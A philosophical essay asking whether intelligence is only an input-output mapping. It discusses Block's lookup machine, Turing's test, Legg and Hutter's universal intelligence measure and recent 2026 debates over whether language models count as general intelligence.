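# Is intelligence only a matter of inputs and outputs? Behaviour, world models, flexible control and self-monitoring

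## What does it mean to call intelligence an input-output mapping?

Intelligence, broadly, is the ability to think, learn and deal well with new situations. People ascribe it to humans, many animals and increasingly computer programs, but they disagree about what it is. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) survey psychologists' definitions. Some of these list mental abilities. One, signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. Other definitions name only a result, such as adapting to one's surroundings. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by a result, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities like planning, but leave open which abilities are required.

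Philosophers have a sharper version of the same disagreement. They ask whether two systems that would respond identically to anything that could happen to them must both be intelligent if one is, or whether one could lack intelligence because of what goes on inside it. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, as in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), rather than being cleverer than someone else.

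### Two ways to add

A mapping pairs every possible input with an output. David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a book on how brains and machines see, gives the example of addition, which pairs (3, 4) with 7. For single digits, the whole mapping fits on a card with 100 entries, because there are ten choices for each of the two digits.

Suppose two children are adding digits. Ann has a card with a table of sums, so to add 3 and 4 she finds the row for 3 and the column for 4 and reads off 7. Ben has no card, so he starts at 3 and counts on four places: 4, 5, 6, 7. They will give the same answers to all 100 questions. Ann and Ben compute the same mapping by different procedures, where a procedure is the series of steps that leads from the input to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) describes two corresponding mathematical notions of a function, as a set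 of input-value pairs or as a rule for getting the value. For example, "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" are different rules that give the same pairs.

Whether two systems share a mapping depends on what one counts as input and output. Ben takes longer over 3 + 9 than over 3 + 1, so if the delay counts as part of the output, he and Ann no longer match. If they are asked for 12 + 5, Ben can count on, but Ann's card has no row for it. However, 12 is not a single digit, so the 100-entry mapping does not include that question, and a larger card could. Similarly, in much of the argument about intelligence, a critic points to a situation that a stored table does not cover, and the defender of the input-output view extends the mapping to cover it.

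Mistakes can still reveal which procedure someone is using. A smudge on the card affects only one of Ann's answers, but if Ben habitually leaves out 6 when he counts, he gets every sum wrong where his count should reach or pass 6. Marr relied on this kind of clue. He observed that different procedures tend to break down in different ways near the limits of what they can do. Experiments on human vision convinced him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first procedure for matching the images from the two eyes.

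### Writing memory into the mapping

An obvious objection is that an intelligent being remembers and learns, so it may answer the same question differently on Tuesday than on Monday. A fixed list of inputs and outputs seems unable to account for that.

A list of inputs and outputs can include behaviour that depends on earlier inputs if each input on the list is the whole history so far. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the example of a simple machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

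| State of the machine | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 |
| S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

The machine's output depends on the sequence of coins, not only the latest one, since a nickel sometimes buys a Coke and sometimes buys nothing. If the machine starts in S1, a first nickel gives nothing, a second nickel gives a Coke, and a dime after the first nickel gives a Coke and change. A second machine that records every coin on a paper roll, and rereads the whole roll after each one, could sell Coke on the same terms. The two machines would share a mapping from histories to outputs, though they store the past differently.

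In their theory, Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function, π, that takes the full record of observations (*o*), rewards (*r*) and the agent's own earlier actions (*a*) and gives a probability for each possible next action. For example, π(*a*₃ | *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂) is the probability of a particular third action given everything before it. A companion paper, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), places no restrictions on the agent's internal workings.

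Learning fits in the same way, as one of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and a right guess wins the coins. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which comes up half the time, against a quarter each for none and two. If each coin lands heads with probability *p*, two heads come up with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "two" becomes the better guess once *p* is above two-thirds. A player who learns will start with "one" and change to "two" after seeing enough heads. The mapping stays the same throughout, because it already assigns "one" to short or mixed histories and "two" to long histories full of heads.

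So a mapping from whole input histories to outputs can describe a system that remembers and learns. It also covers what the system would have done in situations that never arise, so it includes more than the behaviour somebody happens to observe. A critic has to make the stronger claim that two systems could give the same output for every possible history and still differ in intelligence. No test of outputs alone could tell such a pair apart.

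Language models are a real example of a mapping from histories, because at each step they turn the text so far into probabilities for the next piece of text. A language model is a neural network, a computer program made of many simple connected units, trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and act. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers choose the training examples and method, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network uses to compute the probabilities from the text.

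### Evidence, essence and explanation

Arguments about behaviour and intelligence often conflate three claims. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that behaviour is our evidence for intelligence. Block, who thinks internal processing matters, says that we normally judge a system's intelligence by its input-output capacities, but that these can mislead us.

Evidence of this sort is always a sample. An examiner who has asked a candidate twenty questions has seen twenty entries of an enormous mapping. If the candidate bought the answers beforehand, the examiner will overrate the candidate, but a twenty-first question might well have exposed the mistake. Ordinary cheating is therefore no counterexample to the claim that intelligence consists in having the right mapping, because the cheat does not have the mapping of a person who knows the subject.

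The question of whether intelligence is only a matter of inputs and outputs is about what intelligence consists in. Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that having the right actual and possible behaviour is sufficient for being intelligent. Such behaviour need not be necessary. A behaviourist can accept that a clever person may be paralysed, or may see some advantage in pretending to be stupid, and still hold that the right behaviour is sufficient.

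There is also the claim that the mapping explains intelligent behaviour. Here the input-output view is on weaker ground. If somebody asks why Ben said 7, it does not help to reply that his mapping pairs (3, 4) with 7, because that is the fact in need of explaining. Marr's account of explanation is useful at this point. He held that to understand an information-processing device completely one has to describe it at three levels:

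- The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The level of representation and algorithm covers how it does so: the form in which it holds the information and the steps it takes.
- The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

His example was a cash register, which adds. It might do so by writing numbers in base ten and carrying when a column exceeds nine, and it might be built of wheels or transistors. A child who carries digits on paper may follow the same algorithm in a very different material. The levels constrain one another only loosely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value, meaning the highest average payoff when each outcome is weighted by its probability. A system could work out every average and compare them,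 or it could imagine a few possible outcomes and average those, which would often lead to the same choice.

Marr's top level can explain why a system computes one function rather than another. Marr asked why a cash register adds instead of multiplying. He answered that buying nothing should cost nothing, that the order of the goods should not change the bill, and that only addition fits these and the other constraints of shopping. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress this "why", which they think most commentators have overlooked. Their example is a brainstem circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit computes integration, which is the right operation because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity over time. The mapping and this fact about the eye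 together explain why the brain needs integration rather than some other operation, but they don't explain how the neurons carry it out.

The word "behaviourism" has encouraged the confusion because it names two different views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) separates logical behaviourism from scientific behaviourism. Logical behaviourism is a philosophers' thesis that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about how people are disposed to behave. Scientific behaviourism was the attempt by psychologists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner to explain behaviour without mentioning internal states. Behaviourism about intelligence could be right even if these psychologists were wrong about how to explain behaviour. Ben adds by counting, but that does not mean adding consists in counting, since Ann adds without it. Similarly, discovering how humans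 produce intelligent behaviour does not by itself settle what intelligence is.

### How much of the inside counts?

Behaviourists about the mind in general had trouble defining individual mental states. According to Block, a behaviourist takes a desire to be a set of facts of the form "It will emit O given I". But how a person acts on a desire depends on her other mental states. She will reach for something she wants only if she knows what it is and has no stronger reason to hold back. So behaviourists cannot list the inputs and outputs for that desire alone.

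Functionalists responded by defining a mental state by its causal role, which includes its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs. Block gives a deliberately crude theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Without the words "pain" and "worry", the theory describes only two states. Skin damage causes the first, which causes both the cry and the second, and the second causes the wrinkled brow. Anything with two states related in this way fits the description, whatever it is made of. As Block points out, a simple machine with artificial skin and a tape-recorded "Ouch" could fit it and feel no pain, so a serious functionalist needs a much richer theory.

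Functionalists who say that internal organisation counts also have to decide which details of it count. The paper-roll machine has a different state for every sequence of coins, while Block's machine has only two, so at that level of detail they are different machines. But if we treat all the rolls that leave a nickel's credit as one state, and all those that leave none as another, the paper-roll machine also fits the two-state table.

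Input-output functionalists say that what happens between a system's inputs and outputs doesn't matter to whether it thinks. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a version of this position for thought, but claims only that laws of nature tie conscious experience to inputs and outputs. In his view, whether something thinks depends on how the states of its brain's output surface (the motor neurons, in a human being) depend on earlier states of its input surface (the sensory neurons). The wiring between the two could be anything. Behaviourists look at what the body is disposed to do, whereas Pelczar looks at the edge of the brain, or of whatever does a brain's job. Mainstream functionalists, as he calls them, also require the right organisation in between. Some philosophers require still more, and think that only a living organism can have a mind like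 ours.

A person can be a functionalist about beliefs and desires and a behaviourist about intelligence. Block thought many philosophers were sympathetic to this combination, and he attacked it in his 1981 paper. His own view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His main example is an imagined lookup machine, which answers by finding the conversation so far in a stored list and reading out the next line. Psychologism does not require thinking the way humans do. Block would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He rules out certain kinds of processing without saying which kinds are good enough. He writes that the lookup machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and he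 wishes he could say more.

Other accounts do say more, and five internal functions come up again and again:

- A world model is internal information from which a system can predict how its surroundings will change, including as a result of its own actions.
- Planning is choosing an action by working out the consequences of the alternatives before acting.
- Flexible control is the ability to hold a goal, override a habitual response and change strategy when the goal or the situation changes.
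- Learning to learn is getting better at acquiring new skills through experience of earlier, related tasks.
- Self-monitoring is tracking one's own states and performance, for example how likely one's answer is to be right, and using that to guide what one does.

A driver who finds her usual bridge closed might use several of these abilities within a minute. She stops herself from turning down the familiar road, recalls how the other streets connect, compares two detours and checks a map because she is unsure of one of them. Someone who holds the input-output view can accept all of this. Legg and Hutter say that an agent without such abilities would do worse across a wide range of environments, so they regard the abilities as implicit in their definition.

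The disagreement is over whether world models, flexible control and self-monitoring are practical requirements for intelligent behaviour or part of what makes a system intelligent. Any system we could actually build may need them to behave well in enough situations, and mathematics, engineering and experiment can investigate whether it would. But a proof that every practical machine needs a world model would not settle whether a system that behaved the same way without one would be intelligent.

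## Why define intelligence by behaviour alone?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the behavioural view its classic defence in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that an intelligent act doesn't need a hidden mental act behind it, as people often suppose, such as silently consulting the rules of strategy before moving a bishop. Consulting a rule is also something people do well or badly, since a player can recall a maxim that doesn't fit the position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that act would need one too, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start to act intelligently.

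Ryle took intelligence to be a matter of skills and capacities. One good performance isn't enough to show that someone has a skill, so we also have to consider what else they do and would do. In one of his examples, a drunk at a chessboard happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck because most of his moves break the rules and he probably wouldn't repeat this one if the position came up again. Ryle also separated skills from habits, which produce the same act each time. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks shows skill by adjusting to every foothold.

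Block quotes Ryle's remark that to have a disposition is "not to be in a particular state". For Ryle, brittleness is the fact that glass breaks easily, rather than a cause of the breaking. A behaviourist can agree that the structure of the glass makes it break easily and still define brittleness as breaking easily, because materials with quite different structures are brittle too.

### Turing's test

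The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator puts written questions to an unseen man and woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, and the usual version today sets a machine against a human of either sex.

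One of the main attractions of judging by behaviour is that it protects against prejudice. In Turing's test, written messages keep the machine's looks and voice out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, applied the same thought to Martians and robots. He thought that if they used language as we do, we would have as much right to credit them with knowledge of how it works as we have with a human speaker, however different their mechanisms were from ours.

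But the game has a bias of its own, because the machine must pass for human. Turing acknowledged that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail because it thinks in a way very unlike ours. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. He therefore treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

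Scholars dispute whether Turing also meant to define thinking. In his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland says that Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French all read it as offering a definition, but he finds no evidence for their reading. Turing called the game a "criterion", and in a 1952 BBC broadcast he said he was not trying to define thinking. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, agrees with Copeland and quotes Turing's remark from that broadcast that his question was "not the same" as whether machines think but was near enough. The texts favour Copeland. The distinction matters because a definition has to hold for every machine we can imagine, while a criterion need only be reliable for machines we might meet.

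Even as a criterion, the test depends on the judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in the 1960s with about 200 lines of code. It searched each message for key words in order of rank, so "My father is afraid of everybody" would trigger one of its "father" replies, such as asking what else came to mind about him. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

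Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human correctly after five minutes of questioning. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in March 2025 researchers there found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans, so they were right only 27% of the time. But Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test to pass. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and a system that gets through the first may fail the second.

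Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are, so Block removes the judge from the behaviourist's account. In his improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to anything anybody might type, including questions no judge would think of. He doubts that a behaviourist could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

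### A score for every policy

Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure replaces "sensible" with a number and extends the idea beyond conversation. They score a policy, the rule that gives an agent's action for each history, as follows:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

The terms have these meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and *π* is the policy.
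- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the rewards never total more than 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of an environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that an agent with this policy can expect in that environment, averaged over any chance events.

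The weights express Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this advice will tend to do well where the weights are largest.

Suppose that only three environments exist. In each, an agent repeatedly chooses one of two buttons to press, and a perfect run earns a total reward of 1. One agent, the learner, tries simple patterns and keeps whatever works. The other, the memoriser, has stored the exact sequence that earns the full reward in the third environment. It presses that sequence everywhere, so it earns 0.5 in each of the other two. The complexities are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic short.

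| Environment | *K* | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Memoriser's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The paying button follows a fixed irregular sequence | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.5/16, or about 0.356. The memoriser scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/16, which is 0.25. Perfect play in the third environment adds only 1/16, so it does not make up for mediocre play in the simpler two.

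The agent affects its score only through *V*, and it affects *V* only through how likely it is to take each action after each history. If we replaced the agent with any other device that had the same probabilities, the score would stay the same, so Block's lookup machine would score as well as a person with the same policy. *K* measures the complexity of the environment, not the agent, so a clumsy or enormous internal design doesn't lower the score.

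Speed doesn't count either, unless the environment rewards it. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reads Turing and Ryle as taking intelligence to be behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, which he presumes includes being quick enough. Legg and Hutter could account for speed by adding environments in which late answers earn less reward.

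Another reason to define intelligence by behaviour is that researchers can test it. The Legg-Hutter score is only partly testable. No procedure can compute *K* for every environment, so people can only estimate the score from a sample of tasks. The values of *K* also depend on the choice of reference computer, which can change how two agents rank. Still, sceptics and enthusiasts can agree on what would count as a higher score.

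Some researchers also want the definition to include a condition on a system's internals. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, criticises definitions like Legg and Hutter's as "largely implementation-neutral" and requires an intelligent system to hold internal information that is useful for prediction and control. He compares an agent that learns the rule behind a simple task with one that memorises every case. Both act perfectly in training. When he varies the amount of irrelevant detail across 1,000 environments, the rule learner succeeds in all of them and the memoriser in 54%. A defender of Legg and Hutter can fairly reply that testing the agents in a wider range of environments revealed the difference without any need to examine their internals.

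### Definitions by capability

Dennett extended the behavioural approach to beliefs and goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we calculate what the currents in its circuits will do. From the design stance, we assume it works as its programmers intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as if it wants to win and knows the position, and expect the move a sensible player would choose. Against a strong program, only the third is practical. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour over a wide range of situations, the system really has beliefs and goals. He expects such a system to have a complex internal structure, but doesn't make that part of the test.

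AI developers have also mostly defined their target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by performance. The term roughly means an AI with the breadth of ability that humans have. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made it a principle to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. They grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top 10%, a "virtuoso" one matches the top 1%, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. They gave the chatbots of 2023 the lowest grade, "emerging".

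OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese survey of rival definitions, quotes the charter and reports that DeepMind now also divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing. Naming separate abilities makes such a scheme look more like an account of the mind, but the evidence for each ability is still performance on tasks.

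Even when intelligence is defined by capability, one has to decide what counts as the system. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither gave a definition or a threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the agent has to work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The two setups are different mappings from inputs to outputs, since the second has a memory that the first lacks.

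### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika had earlier suggested in *AI Is Evolving* that it "may already be here", judging by the range of tasks that AI models can do. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. They then drop requirements that no individual human meets. According to Johnson, they say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

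Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first consists of ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third consists of revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Leading language models reach the first two tiers, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are intelligent by the standards we apply to individual people. They add that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines in the same way.

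They also turn some supposedly internal requirements into behavioural ones. Critics say that language models have no world model. According to the comment, as quoted by a reader at Daily Nous, having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". On that reading, anything that answers enough what-if questions correctly has a world model, however it finds the answers. Critics who use "world model" to mean internal information that the system uses to make its predictions will not accept this.

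In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that humans and language models are not two comparable black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds work, but we built language models and know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence, so to establish AGI we would need evidence that the mechanism could not fully account for what the system does. This standard is too demanding, because if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, we would not conclude that humans had never been intelligent. We can also know that training rewards good predictions without knowing what procedure a trained network uses to make them.

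The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of this point at Daily Nous. We usually judge whether fruit is real at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that the shop stocked good imitations. Similarly, he says, knowing that a human brain produced some answers is relevant to what those answers show, and it is not prejudice to take that into account. Maudlin is right that identical behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. This weakens the argument from how we judge one another, because we also rely on background knowledge that other people are built like us. At best, that argument shows that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, not that intelligence consists in behaviour.

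Another reply comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a response they published in *Nature*. The first of their two complaints is that success on fixed tests, which developers can train for, doesn't show that a system copes with new and changing situations. A behaviourist can accept this entirely, and the three use Legg and Hutter's definition to support it. The results for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the response, show why breadth matters. 吴 reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, but only 41.4% on a test closer to real office work.

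They also object that similar outputs can come from different processes. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. This suggests a difference in processing. However, confidence is also part of the output, so a behaviourist could also count this difference against the models.

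Other critics question what the comment means by general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body, although some of the things humans can do need one.

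### From dispositions to capacities

Block reviews three older objections that turned philosophers against behaviourism about the mind in general. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that how a person acts on a desire depends on her other mental states. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it, and we can also imagine perfect actors who behave as if they were in pain without ever feeling any. The third objection is that paralysed people can be in pain without being disposed to do anything about it.

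Block noticed that these objections are much weaker against behaviourism about intelligence. They show that an intelligent being need not be disposed to act intelligently, but they don't show that an unintelligent being could have the full disposition to do so. An actor can groan convincingly without feeling pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent actor could keep giving intelligent answers to any question whatever.

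Block then repairs the remaining weakness by defining intelligence as a capacity instead of a disposition. Roughly, the two differ in form:

- Disposition: if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*.
- Capacity: if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it gives output *o*.

A chess master paralysed by the poison curare has no disposition to play well, but she keeps the capacity, because she would play well if her muscles worked. A genius who plays the fool keeps it too, because she would answer sensibly if she wanted to. The Chisholm-Geach objection fails for the same reason, since odd beliefs and desires can stop people from using their intelligence without removing the capacity to use it.

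This version mentions internal states, which may seem strange for a behaviourist, but Block replies that the behaviourist can describe them in physical terms, such as whether a machine's fuses are intact. He admits that the question of which states may appear in the "if" clause needs more work. Without some limit, a stone would have the capacity for conversation, since it would talk sensibly if its internal state were that of a human brain. A natural limit would allow only changes that let a system use abilities it already has, such as mending a fuse or supplying a motive. But we may have to know something about how the system works to tell those changes from ones that give it new abilities.

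Block strengthened the view he meant to refute. In its final form, the view is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He designed the lookup machine to have that capacity but no intelligence.

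## Can a system behave intelligently and have no intelligence?

Block thinks a system can behave intelligently and have no intelligence, and offers the lookup machine as an example. One such system would refute the view that conversational intelligence is a capacity for sensible replies.

### The lookup machine

The description starts with a one-hour time limit. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later restatement of the argument, points out that a keyboard has a finite number of keys and that nobody can type faster than a certain speed. So two people could type only finitely many strings of characters in an hour. Most are gibberish. A large and clever team goes through them all and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one speaker makes sense. The machine will take that speaker's part, while the other speaker, the judge, can say anything. What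 counts as sensible depends on the judge's remarks, so nonsense is a sensible reply if the judge asks for it.

In the first version of the machine, the team records all these sensible strings on tape. The judge types a remark, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up, and it always finds a string because the tape holds every sensible one.

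The second version is a tree. For each opening remark the judge could type, the programmers write one sensible reply. Below that reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those remarks, and so on. Any conversation is then a path down the tree. Block suggests that the programmers keep the replies consistent by imitating a specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

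Suppose the judge begins by saying that his dog Rex is ill. A few of the entries might look like this:

| The judge's remarks so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| My dog Rex is ill. | Oh dear. Has he seen a vet? |
| My dog Rex is ill. / Not yet. | I should take him today, then. |
| My dog Rex is ill. / Not yet. / What's his name again? | Rex, dear. |
| My dog Max is ill. / Not yet. / What's his name again? | Max, dear. |
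| My dog Rex is ill. / Not yet. / Xyxyxyxy | Is something wrong with your keyboard? |

The left-hand column leaves out the machine's own remarks because the judge's remarks already determine them, as McDermott notes. After the first remark, the machine prints the reply in the top row. After the second, it looks up the first two remarks together, and after the third, all three. The third reply seems to require memory of the first remark, but the machine never picks out the dog's name or stores it. It prints "Rex" because the programmers wrote one entry for a dog named Rex and a separate entry for a dog named Max.

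If the judge had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, a three-turn conversation would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies. A real judge could type so many different remarks that the tree would be far too big to build, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

Posting on an internet forum as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that the programmers do not need to foresee every idea a judge could have, including theories nobody has thought of yet, because they go through every sequence of letters and spaces that fits into the hour. One of those sequences describes a laser, and another describes a similar device that breaks the laws of physics. The programmers only have to answer each one as an intelligent person would.

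McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognizable as a machine. Each entry must therefore also specify when to print each character, so that the machine reproduces her pauses.

By the definition under attack, this machine is intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that very pun as a reply to that very conversation, and the other programmers may remark on how clever their colleague is. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

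- The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
- The machine is not intelligent.
- Therefore that capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

A critic might deny the first premise by comparing the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because there is a person at the other end. But that person has to hear each question before answering it, while the lookup machine's programmers never hear the judge. Even if they had died years ago, the machine would still select the right reply from what they stored, so the capacity to answer sensibly belongs to the machine.

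Block accepts that a programmed machine could have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the answers it worked out would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did a lot to produce it.

Psychologism requires slightly more than this conclusion, namely two systems with the same actual and possible behaviour, only one of which is intelligent. Block admits that he hasn't quite described such a pair, because a machine can answer sensibly without answering exactly as any real person would. But he says the programmers could fill in the tree using a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha, so that every reply is the one she would give. Then she and the machine would have the same input-output mapping for the hour.

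### From typed talk to a whole robot

A behaviourist could concede all this and reply that intelligence may consist in the right behaviour of every kind, not only in conversation. A lookup machine for all behaviour faces an extra difficulty, because light, sound and pressure seem to vary continuously. If they do, there are infinitely many possible inputs even in one second, and no list could contain them all.

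Block gives two reasons for thinking that a finite list would be enough. Suppose a thin covering over your sense organs rounded off every signal, so that 0.111… became 0.11. If the rounding were fine enough, he says, it would make no difference to your mind or behaviour. But he puts more weight on an argument about our concept of intelligence, which doesn't depend on human physiology. Imagine Martians who look, act and even think as we do, except that their eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Their eyes would be no reason to deny that they are intelligent. Yet they can receive only finitely many visual inputs in a finite time. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures with nine dots, and 512² = 262,144 possible sequences of two such pictures. More dots and longer sequences give much larger numbers, but these are still finite.

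So programmers could in principle list every sensory history that such a being might have in its lifetime and store a movement for each. A robot that looked up its movements in this list could do whatever the being could do. McDermott thinks the list is harder to specify than it sounds, because the programmers would have to consider much of the surrounding world. For example, the judge might challenge the robot to ping-pong, or a jet might fly over and call for comment. He therefore considers only typed conversation. He thinks that if the typing machine has mental states, the robot presumably does too, so the simpler case can settle the question.

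### What the machine rules out

If the lookup machine example works, it shows that one way of producing intelligent behaviour is not intelligent. Block leaves open which other ways are good enough. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information differently, as if a different engineer had designed them. One engineer might store facts as English sentences and write rules for reasoning in English. Another might translate each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because their design differs from ours. He objects to the lookup machine because of how it works, and would do so whether or not it resembled us.

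Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is "of the most elementary sort". Although he says that all the intelligence on show belongs to the programmers, his objection doesn't depend on the answers being borrowed. In footnote 16 he says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being through a cosmic accident, without any programmers.

Block cannot say what the missing "richness" is, and he argues that he doesn't have to. If someone offered a definition of life which implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a theory of life. This is a fair defence of the counterexample, but without an account of richness we can't use the argument to decide whether a system is intelligent when its processing is richer than a lookup and still very unlike ours.

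Block thinks that even rich processing may not be enough for intelligence. He imagines a robot double of you whose head contains a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychology. When asked for your favourite philosopher, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot is asked the same question, a device gives the person inside a description of its sound. The person deduces from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. This deduction is complex because it tracks your own thinking. Block still suspects that the robot only simulates your thinking, though he admits that he has not properly argued for this. In a footnote, he suggests that the robot's internal states do not cause one another in the ways that your mental states do. He does not say how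 close the match has to be, but the requirement can't be so strict that it excludes the Martians.

### A new meaning for "intelligent"?

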